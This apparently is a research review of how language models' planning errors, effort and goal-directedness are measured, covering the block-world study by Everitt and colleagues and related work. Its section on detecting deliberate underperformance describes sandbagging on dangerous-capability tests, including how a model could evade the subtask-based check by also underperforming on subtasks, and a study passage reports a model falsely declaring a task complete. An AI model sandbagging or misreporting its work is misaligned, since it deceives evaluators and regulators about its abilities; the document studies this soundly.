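steps. A model that is right 99% of the time per step can do 69 steps with even odds of making no mistake. At 99.9% it can do 693. A test of single steps would barely register the difference between these models, but one can handle tasks ten times as long as the other.

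The actual models did worse than this, because their error rate rose as the task went on. Almost all of them got the first step right nearly every time. But without written reasoning, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models that Sinha and colleagues compared had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

Long conversations are harder for models in general, but the models' own earlier mistakes reduced accuracy further. Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the totals were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the model was. Even very large models, which were nearly perfect with a clean record, did worse when it contained errors. A plausible explanation is that training teaches a model to continue a text in the way it began, so a model that has seen many wrong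 sums is likely to produce another.

Qwen3 models in reasoning mode didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Training that rewards correct answers may have weakened the habit of continuing the pattern. The models may also work on each turn more independently because the record leaves out their reasoning from earlier turns. Deleting the earlier turns helped models without a reasoning mode, which supports the second explanation.

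Written reasoning also let models do much more in a single turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably add more than about six numbers, while DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart, could do over 100 steps. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These results show that models can differ greatly in execution alone, but the task is far simpler than most real work. An agent booking a trip has many possible actions at each step, and it can often notice and undo a mistake.

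Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that a constant error rate fits badly. They propose that small errors accumulate in a model's attention mechanism, the part that determines which earlier tokens affect the next one, and that the output goes wrong when the accumulated error crosses a threshold. Their formula has two parameters: a noise rate r, and the number q of directions in which the output can go wrong. When q is 2, it simplifies to

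accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r c²))

where c is the length of the task. If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. A constant error rate that gave 98% at length 50 would still give about 93% at length 200. Accumulated noise can therefore produce a sudden collapse even if the model uses the same correct method throughout.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight repetitive tasks with about 200,000 prompts, and the formula fitted well in most cases. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, possibly because the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. When the prompt made the model use a single method, the formula fitted again.

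### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

A paper by Apple researchers had already started a public argument in June 2025 about what a sudden collapse in performance means. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on four puzzles of adjustable size.

The best known of the four puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. One of the other two puzzles involves swapping rows of checkers, and the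 other involves stacking blocks.

Every reasoning model tested fell to nearly zero accuracy once a puzzle was large enough. The models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, but near the point of collapse they began to write less, although they mostly had plenty of their token allowance left. The drop in reasoning length was largest for o3-mini and smaller for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the models were given the solution algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, they still failed at about the same puzzle size. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had a fundamental limit on their ability to reason.

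Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the tests were at fault. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet the original paper included such puzzles and marked models as failing them. Lawsen also argued that models were cutting long answers short. In another person's replication, a model wrote part of a Hanoi solution and then added "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". When Lawsen asked several models for a short program to print the 15-disk Hanoi solution, they usually got it right, although there were only a few trials.

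Lawsen was right about the unsolvable puzzles, and Shojaee and colleagues removed them in a revised version. They replied that most models had already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 moves to solve.

The argument about long answers explains less. Lawsen estimates that a 64,000-token allowance is enough for the 12-disk solution, but most models' accuracy collapsed before nine disks. Lawsen suggests that models may stop before they need to. But a model that stopped early would leave a short list of correct moves, whereas these models made illegal ones. With eight disks, the first error typically came around move 40 of 255. The program is also a standard textbook exercise, so writing it shows that a model knows the method, but not that it can carry it out or find a method for an unfamiliar puzzle.

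Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both sides of the argument with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time to keep each answer short, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. When they used only solvable versions of River Crossing, it reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where far fewer sequences work. The difficulty in River Crossing therefore didn't come from the puzzle's size or the length of the answer.

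Execution errors probably explain much of the Hanoi result. Raju and Netrapalli gave their models an explicit rule for which disk to move and labelled the disks in random order so that a memorised solution wouldn't help. Accuracy still collapsed, following the curve expected from accumulated noise. This also explains why supplying the algorithm hadn't helped in Apple's experiment. The models already had the right procedure but had trouble carrying it out hundreds of times without an error. *LEAD* (2026) uses a finer version of this test, in which the model writes both the move and the resulting position, to separate bad choices of move from errors in tracking the position.

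With enough support, a model can avoid these slips. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system for the 20-disk puzzle, which takes just over a million moves. The system prompts the model for one move at a time and repeats each prompt until one answer leads the others by a set number of votes.

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) still found sudden collapses across nine puzzles when they tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. They argue that genuine algorithmic reasoning should decline gradually, so an abrupt fall suggests fragile shortcuts. That inference fails for the Tower of Hanoi, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A solver with a 99.9% chance of getting each move right would succeed 77% of the time with eight disks, 36%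 with ten and 2% with twelve.

Apple's observation of a collapse has therefore held up, but not the strongest interpretation of it. The failures on short River Crossing puzzles are better evidence of missing ability, because a solution of 11 moves gives a model few chances to slip. But Gemini 2.5 Pro had no trouble with puzzles of that size, so the failure was specific to particular models.

Whether execution errors should count against planning competence depends on what the test is meant to measure. A model that can't write out 1,023 moves correctly can't construct that plan unaided, but it can construct it if it is able to write and run a program. Shojaee and colleagues deliberately excluded such tools, comparing their test to a maths exam that forbids software. That's reasonable for studying what a model can do by itself, but the results are weak evidence about what an agent with those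 tools can do.

### Whether models try less on harder problems

Apple's most surprising finding was that models' effort fell near the limit of their ability, and some newer models show the same drop. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) compares failed attempts at mathematical problems of increasing difficulty. Claude Opus 4.6 used an average of 101,700 tokens per failed attempt at the easiest level and 73,900 at the hardest. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average fell from 31,300 to 19,900. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, instead used slightly more tokens at the hardest level than at the easiest.

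Writing out a thousand Hanoi moves may be a poor test of what the best models can do, because the task is so tedious. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) offered 20 models a choice between shorter and longer versions of the same task. Models generally picked the shorter version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative, and the gap was larger in more capable models.

By contrast, *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several mental skills, reports that essentially every model reasons longer on harder questions. *OckBench* (2025) shows broadly the same for OpenAI's reasoning models, although their token use varied a lot on problems they rarely solved. In *TopoBench* (2026), a test of hard puzzles, DeepSeek V3.2 sometimes gave up explicitly, but only after writing at least 22,000 tokens.

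Results for Claude Opus 4.6 fall on both sides. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) tested it on turning textbook logic into a form that a computer can check, and its typical failure used four to six times as many reasoning tokens as its typical success. The two results are compatible, because a model may use more reasoning tokens as problems get harder and cut back only when they are far beyond its ability, as Shojaee and colleagues described.

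Token counts can't show whether more effort would have helped, because a model that stops early may be facing a problem it couldn't have solved anyway, and one that writes a great deal may be repeating itself. For example, *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026) reports that people spent up to 13 times longer on hard path-drawing puzzles than on easy ones, while models barely increased their reasoning. A step-by-step format made the models write up to five times as much, but they still reached what the paper calls a rigid limit on capability.

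A failed plan can reflect missing ability, faulty execution or too little effort. A planning score is therefore a lower bound on competence, and is close to the true level only if the model tries. An evaluator can put a survey or a plan in the prompt and see whether the score rises, but can't supply effort this way. Everitt and colleagues instead measure each ability a task needs separately, then work out how well the model should do on the whole task if it used those abilities fully.

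## Comparing whole tasks with their parts to measure goal-directedness

Everitt and colleagues published their experiment in April 2025. They use *composite task* to mean a task that needs several abilities together, and *subtask* to mean a smaller task that tests one of those abilities alone.

Earlier work separated ability from its use less cleanly. Arike, Donoway and Hobbhahn (2024), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Language Models*, defined goal-directedness as a model's ability to steer the world towards an outcome. They counted both the intention to reach a goal and competence at reaching it, and gave competence more weight because an incompetent agent poses less danger. In their simulated business, GPT-4o did better than GPT-3.5 Turbo, partly because GPT-3.5 Turbo kept exceeding its budget and was worse at setting priorities and calculating. This shows that GPT-4o was more effective,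 but not whether GPT-3.5 Turbo was trying less. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, instead measured how well one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a goal.

### The formula

Each run of a task ends with a score, called the return, such as the height of a tower in centimetres. Goal-directedness is then

GD = (actual return − random return) / (full-ability return − random return)

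All three returns are averages. The actual return is what the model achieved, and the random return is what it would have achieved by acting at random. The full-ability return is the best that any system with the same abilities could have achieved. In the notation of Everitt and colleagues:

GD(π, c, R) = (E[R_π] − E[R_π₀]) / (max E[R_π*] − E[R_π₀])

Here π is the model's policy, meaning how it chooses its actions, π₀ is the random policy, and c is the model's level of ability. The maximum is over all policies π* with that level of ability.

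In an invented example, five blocks are 9.5, 8.5, 7, 6.5 and 6 cm tall, and the task is to build the tallest tower from two of them. Two blocks chosen at random make a 15 cm tower on average, and the best two make an 18 cm tower. Based on its subtask performance, a strong model should find the best pair every time, but its towers average only 17.1 cm. A weaker model measures blocks badly, so its expected average based on the subtasks is 16.5 cm, and its towers match that.

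| Model | Random | Full ability | Actual | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 15 cm | 18 cm | 17.1 cm | 2.1 / 3 = 0.7 |
| Weak | 15 cm | 16.5 cm | 16.5 cm | 1.5 / 1.5 = 1 |

The strong model builds the taller tower but gets the lower score, because it uses only part of its ability while the weak model uses all of its own.

A score of 0 means the model did no better than chance, and a negative score means it did worse. A score above 1 should be impossible, so it would indicate that the testers had underestimated the model's abilities.

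The formula gives unreliable scores for very weak models. If a model's full-ability return were 15.3 cm, a 0.1 cm error in its average tower height would change its score by about 0.33, compared with 0.03 for the strong model.

Taking ability into account solves a problem with some earlier definitions. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, imagine a stone in a maze that contains cheese. The stone can do nothing to get closer to the cheese, so lying still is as good as anything else it could do, and a careless definition might count it as seeking cheese. In the formula of Everitt and colleagues, all three returns would be equal, and the score would be undefined because it would be zero divided by zero. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively, but they accept that this approach could in theory handle such cases.

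### The block world and its four tasks

The experiment uses a version of Blocksworld in which each block has a random height between 5 and 10 cm. In some tasks, the model doesn't know the heights at the start. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading includes random noise with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's true height. The instructions tell the model that readings may be noisy, that repeated measurements help, and that it can take as many as it likes.

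Measuring each block several times helps because averaging the readings partly cancels out their errors. In the invented example, a model that measures every block once has about a 9% chance of getting a higher reading for the 7 cm block than for the 8.5 cm block. If it averages five readings of each, the chance falls to about 0.1%.

| Composite task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested alone |
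|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest tower from two of them | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive Effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers so that the lower one is as high as possible, and state the answer | Listing possible divisions; calculating the height of the lower tower; picking the best division from a list |
| Plan and Execute | Solve the same problem and build the towers | The three above, and building towers to a given plan |
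| Combined | Solve the same problem and build the towers, without knowing the heights | All five |

Cognitive Effort is a small case of a problem that becomes very hard as the number of blocks grows. Three blocks can be divided into two towers in 3 ways, four blocks in 7 ways and five blocks in 15. In one run, the blocks were 9.35, 7.91 and 6.39 cm tall. The best answer puts the tallest block alone and stacks the other two, so the lower tower is 9.35 cm tall. Any other division leaves a lower tower of less than 8 cm.

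Plan and Execute adds interference. Each action has a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and the environment's reply has a 20% chance of including a Wikipedia excerpt. In one run, the excerpt was about language models. The model had already worked out the right way to divide the blocks but had stacked the wrong ones. It replied that the excerpt was a great explanation and that its task was complete. Its shorter tower was 5.10 cm tall, when 8.86 cm was possible.

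### How the simulation predicts full use of ability

Everitt and colleagues estimate the full-ability return by simulation. For Information Gathering, the simulation works like this:

1. Take the true heights of the blocks from one of the model's actual runs.
2. For each block, draw an error at random from the errors the model made when estimating a height was its only task, and add it to the true height.
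3. Choose the two blocks with the highest estimates, and record the true height of the tower they make.
4. Choose two blocks at random, and record the height of that tower too.

They repeat this 10,000 times. The average from step 3 is the full-ability return, and the average from step 4 is the random return.

Suppose the errors drawn for the five invented blocks are −0.3, −0.9, +0.8, 0 and +0.2 cm. The estimates are then 9.2, 7.6, 7.8, 6.5 and 6.2 cm. The two highest estimates belong to the blocks that are really 9.5 and 7 cm tall, so the tower is 16.5 cm. A model whose errors are usually this large can't be expected to build taller towers, even if it is fully goal-directed.

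The simulation for Cognitive Effort randomly generates as many divisions as the model listed when asked repeatedly for one more. It adds a typical calculation error to each and picks the one that looks best. It then changes that choice by the number of blocks the model was typically off by when choosing from a complete list. The simulation for Plan and Execute also includes typical building errors, and the one for the Combined task includes errors in estimating heights as well.

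Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025: Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash; OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o; and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They used 30 random seeds (numbers that fix the chance events in a run) for each task and subtask, with three, four and five blocks. They excluded runs that a model hadn't finished after about 100 steps, which happened occasionally with the smaller models and rarely with the others.

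### What the models did

Most of the models scored below 1 on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. They too seemed to score slightly below 1 on Information Gathering and the Combined task, but the gap was too small to be certain.

The clearest sign of unused ability was that every model took far fewer measurements per block when it needed the heights for a larger task than when estimating one height was the whole task. The type of larger task made little difference.

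In one run of the Combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each. It then wrote that it should probably take multiple measurements but would proceed for now. It built a poor pair of towers. If the text reflects how the model reached its decision, it had identified a better method and did not use it.

But taking fewer measurements isn't always a sign of low effort. In an Information Gathering run with four blocks, the same model found the best tower with ten measurements. It measured each block once, then measured the two that seemed tallest three more times each. There was little reason to measure the shorter blocks precisely, so a low average per block was good strategy. The goal-directedness score allows for this because it depends on the finished tower. Most models still didn't build the best tower they could have.

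Execution gave a different result. No model did Plan and Execute perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had very high goal-directedness scores on it because they built towers about as well within the larger task as when building was the whole task. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building on its own but no better than the other models at Plan and Execute, so their goal-directedness scores were lower. Everitt and colleagues conclude that goal-directedness isn't strongly related to ability. Eight models are enough to show that a more capable model can be less goal-directed, but too few to show how closely ability and goal-directedness are related in general.

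The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which Everitt and colleagues take as evidence that goal-directedness is partly a stable property of a model. This evidence is weaker than four separate tests would provide, because all four tasks take place in one block world and share subtasks. An error in estimating one of a model's abilities can therefore affect its score on several tasks. Everitt and colleagues say that establishing the property would ideally take hundreds of tasks in tens of domains.

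They also compared the scores with two simpler measures. One is the number of readings a model takes when estimating a single height. Each extra reading helps less than the one before, so a model that continues for longer is arguably more persistent. Ranking the models by their median number of readings gives nearly the same order as the main scores, except for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Ranking them by the mean gives a much weaker match, because some weaker models got stuck repeating the same action.

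The other measure is whether a model persists after a setback. The model has to stack 15 blocks, but the tower collapses at a preset height, and the model can then stop or start again. An older version of GPT-4 Turbo stopped after its tower fell at five blocks. Gemini 1.5 Pro lost a tower of 11 blocks, started again and stacked all 15. The results matched the main scores except for the Gemini models. But models might stop for reasons other than low persistence. They were told that strong winds had caused the collapse and made building very difficult, so a model might have predicted that a second tower would fall too.

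#### Prompts that encourage or discourage

Everitt and colleagues tried to change Gemini 2.0 Flash's performance on Information Gathering by adding a sentence or two to its instructions. Telling it to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that nothing really matters made them worse, especially with five blocks. But encouragement didn't bring its performance close to what the simulation predicted from its abilities.

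*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar asymmetry across a much wider range of tasks, including programming, summarising and creative writing. The study tested five models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, with ten messages. Telling a model that a task was meaningless, or too difficult to be worth the effort, reliably reduced the quality of its work. Encouragement, threats and promises of money had mixed effects, and where they helped, they raised apparent effort more than overall quality. Another language model rated both effort and quality, so the effort ratings may partly reflect how the answers were written.

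An evaluator therefore can't assume that a motivating sentence in the prompt will bring out a model's full ability. Both studies used only short additions to a prompt, so other methods might still raise effort. Everitt and colleagues suggest training models for goal-directedness as a next step.

#### The check against context length

Models often do worse as the text they are working with gets longer, and a composite task produces a longer record than a subtask. This could explain the results even if the models don't lack effort.

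To test this, Everitt and colleagues gave the Gemini models the subtasks one at a time within a single conversation, asking for the height of one block, then the next, and finally for the towers. The models generally did better than on the composite task, even though the record was at least as long. The main exception was Gemini 1.5 Flash, which did worse with long records in some conditions. Length therefore doesn't fully explain the Gemini models' results. The OpenAI and Anthropic models didn't take this test.

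The check also gives the model its next step, so a model might instead do better in this version because it no longer has to work out the steps itself.

### Seeing how the parts combine

Suppose an evaluator applied the method to the trip from Porto to Tartu. Tested on each part alone, a model gets the arrival time right in 90% of cases and reads the coach timetable correctly in 95%. If these errors are independent and the trip needs nothing else, the model should succeed on 85.5% of trips. If it succeeds on only 60%, and acting at random would never succeed, its goal-directedness is 0.6 / 0.855, or about 0.7.

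But the trip also requires the model to work out that it should check the coaches. Neither subtask tests this, because each one specifies what to look up. A model that fails to do this would score 0.7, which would look like a lack of effort, although the missing skill is part of planning competence.

Everitt and colleagues state that their method depends on models working out how the subtasks fit together. They read records of the runs and found that models nearly always came up with the right plan, such as measuring the blocks before comparing ways to stack them. But on the three tasks with two towers, the models needed a hint that their first idea might not be the best, so the researchers told them in the instructions that the problem effectively requires assessing every possible division. With that hint, several models achieved full goal-directedness on Cognitive Effort.

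Even with the hint, the cause of a failure can be unclear. In one Combined run, Gemini 1.5 Flash estimated its three blocks at 6, 8 and 6 cm. It reasoned that the towers should be about 10 cm each and decided to put the 8 cm block with one of the others. This gives towers of 14 and 6 cm, whereas leaving the 8 cm block alone would have given 12 and 8 cm. More measurements wouldn't have corrected this mistake. The model might have found the better answer by comparing all three divisions, as the instructions suggested, so it could have failed through lack of effort or poor reasoning.

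Information Gathering is less exposed to this problem than the other tasks. Its instructions state that readings are noisy and that taking more of them helps, and the only further step is to stack the two tallest blocks. Even the best models seemed to fall short on this task, and it provides the experiment's strongest evidence of unused ability.

### Effort on the subtasks

The method also assumes that small subtasks need less motivation than long composite tasks. If a model doesn't use its full abilities on the subtasks either, the simulation underestimates those abilities and the goal-directedness score is too high.

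The height subtask shows how this can happen. A model can take any number of readings, so its error depends partly on when it stops. In sample runs from the paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet took five readings under ordinary instructions. Gemini 2.0 Flash also took five, both when told that nothing matters and when told to really go for it. The typical error is about 4.5% of a block's height after five readings and would be 1% after a hundred. The simulation treats the larger error as a limit on the model's ability, although the model could have reduced it by taking more readings.

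Everitt and colleagues use the number of readings in this subtask as one of their alternative measures of goal-directedness. That number can't reflect effort and also be purely a measure of ability. A model that took only one reading of every block, in both the subtask and the larger task, could get a perfect score.

They defend the assumption by arguing from their results that if the subtasks had needed as much motivation as the composite tasks, the models would have appeared fully goal-directed, or context length would have explained the decline. This shows that the models used less of their ability on the composite tasks than on the subtasks, but they may not have used all of it on the subtasks.

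Low effort on subtasks makes a model's goal-directedness score too high. If the strong model in the invented example had held back on the subtasks of some harder problem, its full-ability return might be 18.4 cm instead of 18, and its true score would be 2.1 / 3.4, or about 0.62 instead of 0.7. Low effort therefore can't explain the finding that most models fall short of full goal-directedness, but it could easily make the best models look closer to it than they are.

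A model could also try harder on a larger task, or notice a mistake in one part while working on another. This would push scores up, and Everitt and colleagues adjusted their prompts to reduce the effect.

### Competing goals and the skill of knowing when to stop

If training has left a model with a goal it wasn't assigned, such as being brief or prompt, taking a sixth or seventh measurement conflicts with that goal. Everitt and colleagues compare this to a person or animal trying to save energy. They argue that the score still correctly measures how strongly the model pursues the goal in its instructions.

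In April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to be less verbose to its coding assistant's system prompt (the standing instructions that a company gives a model). Combined with other changes to the prompt, the instruction made the model's code worse, even though the model's underlying abilities hadn't changed. Anthropic removed the instruction four days later.

Training agents for efficiency might similarly reduce how much they explore. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) found that agents often failed to discover details of their surroundings, and attributed this to developers optimising them to complete tasks in as few interactions as possible.

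Another interpretation is that models are bad at judging when they have enough information. *CaRT* (2025) treats this as a learnable skill of deciding, at each step, whether to gather more information or answer. On this view, a model that measures each block once has misjudged the value of a second reading rather than held back effort. The height subtask doesn't fully test that judgement, because the model has nothing else to attend to during it.

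The wording of the goal also matters. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that one can describe a goal at many levels of detail, and that a system's behaviour may not show which version it is pursuing. In the two-tower tasks, the goal is to build towers of "roughly equal height" and also to make the lower tower as high as possible. A model that gives more weight to "roughly" could reasonably stop after one reading. In Information Gathering, the goal is a "maximally high" tower, so stopping after one reading is harder to justify.

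### Whether the measure is already saturated

Thomas Kwa, in *GDM paper*, a short online commentary on the study, objects that the measure is mostly saturated, meaning scores are too close to the maximum to be informative. Kwa puts Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet above 95% and GPT-4 above 70%. Another commenter agrees, and says the paper frames the same results differently, emphasising that models are not maximally goal-directed.

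Both descriptions fit the data. Everitt and colleagues asked whether models fully use their abilities, and found that most of the eight did not. Kwa asks whether the test could show that a future model is more goal-directed than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It can't if Claude 3.7 Sonnet is already close to 1, so Kwa's objection is right for comparing newer models.

Near-perfect scores still don't prove that these models were using their full abilities. A model that always stops after five readings could score close to 1 here but much lower on a task that rewards fifty. Everitt and colleagues say that full goal-directedness on one breakdown of a task doesn't guarantee it on others, and that the best tasks are those a model can solve only by using its full abilities. The remedy for saturation is therefore to find tasks on which the best models still don't use their full abilities.

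Such tasks are hard to build. As Kwa notes, the method works only if a task splits cleanly into subtasks and the evaluator can calculate performance on the whole from performance on the parts. Stacking five blocks meets that condition, but it is hard to see how an evaluator would do the calculation for a month of software development.

### Newer models

Nobody appears to have rerun the experiment on newer models. Everitt and colleagues tried some of the reasoning models available at the time but left them out, because these models often made up the environment's replies instead of waiting for them, which made systematic testing difficult. The published scores therefore cover only non-reasoning models, which companies have since largely replaced for demanding work. Reasoning models write much more before they act, so their scores could well be different.

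Effort is now partly a setting that users choose, so a fair rerun would need to use the same setting for the subtasks and the composite task. Its result would apply to the model at that setting. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) compares effort settings in programming agents. At higher settings, agents looked up existing solutions more often and checked their own work more, but neither change reliably improved the results. A longer answer at a higher setting wouldn't by itself show that a model was using its ability more fully.

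*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* studies a reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B, by comparing its moves through a grid with the best possible moves. Unlike a comparison of whole tasks with their parts, this method can't separate low ability from low effort when the model does poorly. The paper uses grids that the model can see in full, partly because language models, including leading ones, did badly when they had to explore. They retraced their steps unnecessarily, and it was hard to tell whether ability or goal-directedness was the cause.

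*Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) provides the closest evidence on newer models and noisy measurements. It simulates a laboratory searching for a good protein among 160,000 candidates, each with a hidden true value. An agent has 60 measurements, which it can use to test new candidates or retest earlier ones, and then nominates one candidate. Measurement noise has a standard deviation of 7.3% of the true value. For comparison, a simple scripted rule tests small changes to its best candidate so far and measures that candidate again a fixed number of times each round.

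| On an artificial set of candidates | Share of measurements spent on retesting | True value of final choice (best possible 8.76) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 |
| Simple scripted rule | 24% | 7.87 |

All five models chose worse candidates than the simple rule did, but they made different mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro often picked a candidate it had measured only once, much as the older models did with blocks. Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 kept measuring the same candidates. On data from a real protein, DeepSeek V3.1 tried an average of only 2.4 different candidates per campaign.

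Karim and Keon then looked for the cause of the excessive retesting. Neither a summary of their readings nor a description of how the candidates' values were built up changed those three models' share of retests by more than five percentage points. A list of untried candidates reduced retesting in all three. On the real protein data, it also closed most of the gap between the final choices of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 and those of the simple rule. These models had apparently run short of new candidates worth trying, which is a problem of ability more than of effort.

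This complicates the idea that more measurements mean more goal-directedness. In the block world, readings were unlimited and carried no penalty, so an extra one could only improve the estimate. When the number is fixed, each repeat uses up a chance to try something new, so persistence can make the result worse. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) found another form of poor exploration. Agents had 50 rounds to learn which of two partners was better at a job. They usually settled on one within the first few rounds and stayed with it, and in many runs it was the worse one.

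Current models therefore still gather information badly in some settings. But neither study measured the necessary abilities separately to predict how well the models should have done, so neither gives a goal-directedness score as Everitt and colleagues define it.

### Detecting deliberate underperformance

Kwa suggests the measure could still help evaluators detect when a test has failed to bring out a model's full ability. One such case is *sandbagging*, which *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) defines as the deliberate suppression of demonstrated capability on evaluations. A model might sandbag on a test of dangerous abilities, for example, if a high score would lead its developer to restrict it. Regulators and companies that rely on such tests would then underestimate what the model can do.

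Sandbagging is hard to detect because, as *Propensities Please* (2026) points out, it is underperformance relative to a capability that may be unknown. The method of Everitt and colleagues estimates a model's capability on a task from its performance on the parts. If a model does every part of a dangerous task well but fails at the whole, its goal-directedness score will be low, and an unexpectedly low score would be a reason to investigate.

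The method would not detect a model that underperformed on the subtasks as well as the whole task. If the strong model that can build an 18 cm tower deliberately gave bad height estimates in the subtask, the simulation might predict only 16.5 cm. The model could then build 16.5 cm towers and get a perfect score of 1, exactly like the honest weak model. The method would work best if the subtasks looked harmless or came from ordinary work, so that the model had no reason to hide its ability.

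A low score also can't show that a model underperformed deliberately. The score could equally result from a habit of stopping early, a preference for short answers or a failure to see how the parts combine. Other detection methods have a similar problem. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained models to underperform and another tried to identify them. The training sometimes accidentally made models worse at tasks where they weren't supposed to underperform, which can cause false alarms.

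In principle, a negative score would be much stronger evidence. A model that does reliably worse than chance must be using some knowledge of the right answer to avoid it. Psychologists use this principle in two-choice tests to detect faked memory loss, but it may not work well for language models. *Below-Chance Blindness* reports that small models told to underperform tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers.

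It may be easier to keep the task the same and change only what the model is told about it. *Propensities Please* uses harmless data-analysis problems and, in one condition, tells the model that they belong to a test of dangerous abilities. If the model does worse in that condition, its results in the other show that it can do better, so there is no need to divide the task into parts or simulate anything. Ordinary explanations, such as a general preference for brevity or a gap in planning ability, are also less likely because they should affect both conditions. But the comparison measures a general tendency to underperform on dangerous-capability tests, and can't show how much ability a model concealed on any particular one.

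## Measuring goal pursuit by prediction, by drift and from inside the model

Everitt and colleagues can score goal-directedness only on tasks that divide cleanly into parts. Other researchers avoid that restriction by measuring how well a goal predicts what a system does, giving an agent a goal and trying to draw it away, looking for the goal and the plan in a model's internal activity, or checking whether a model's errors repeat. None of these designs first measures each ability the task requires, so a model that lacks skill can look like one that isn't pursuing the goal.

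### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott and colleagues build their measure on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps them predict it. In their example, a mouse is in the middle of a small grid, and cheese is equally likely to be on its left or right. The mouse goes left or right, scoring +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it misses.

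They compare the mouse with a range of imaginary cheese-seekers, from useless to perfect. Each takes an action with a probability proportional to

exp(β × expected value of the action)

When β is 0, the seeker picks a side at random, and as β grows it goes for the cheese more reliably. For any given success rate, this formula describes the most random behaviour that achieves it, so it assumes as little as possible about the mouse. The evaluator finds the β that predicts the mouse best, and the score is the improvement over guessing at random:

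score = average log-probability of the mouse's choices − log(1/2)

Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best β is log 2, which gives the two directions weights of 2 and 1/2, and so probabilities of 80% and 20%. The average log-probability is then 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. A random guess gets −0.69, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two actions.

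We can't tell from the 80% figure why the mouse sometimes goes the wrong way. It may want the cheese every time but smell its location correctly only 80% of the time, or it may have a perfect nose and little interest in the cheese. The last column below shows what each mouse would score on Everitt and colleagues' formula, which accounts for ability.

| Mouse | Goes towards the cheese | Prediction score | Score relative to ability |
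|---|---|---|---|
| Good nose, keen | 100% | 0.69 | 1 |
| Poor nose, keen | 80% | 0.19 | 1 |
| Good nose, half-hearted | 80% | 0.19 | 0.6 |
| Good nose, always flees | 0% | 0.69 | −1 |

The keen mouse with the poor nose tries as hard as it can, but its prediction score is as low as the half-hearted mouse's. The mouse that flees the cheese scores high because its movements can be predicted perfectly from where the cheese is. MacDermott and colleagues note that a minus sign could mark such cases.

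If the evaluator records what the mouse smelled instead of where the cheese was, a mouse with a poor nose that always follows it is perfectly predictable and scores 0.69. The measure can therefore allow for poor perception when the evaluator knows what the system perceived, but it can't allow for slips in carrying out a choice. When MacDermott and colleagues took an agent that moved optimally through a grid with a cliff and made a growing share of its moves random, its score fell towards zero.

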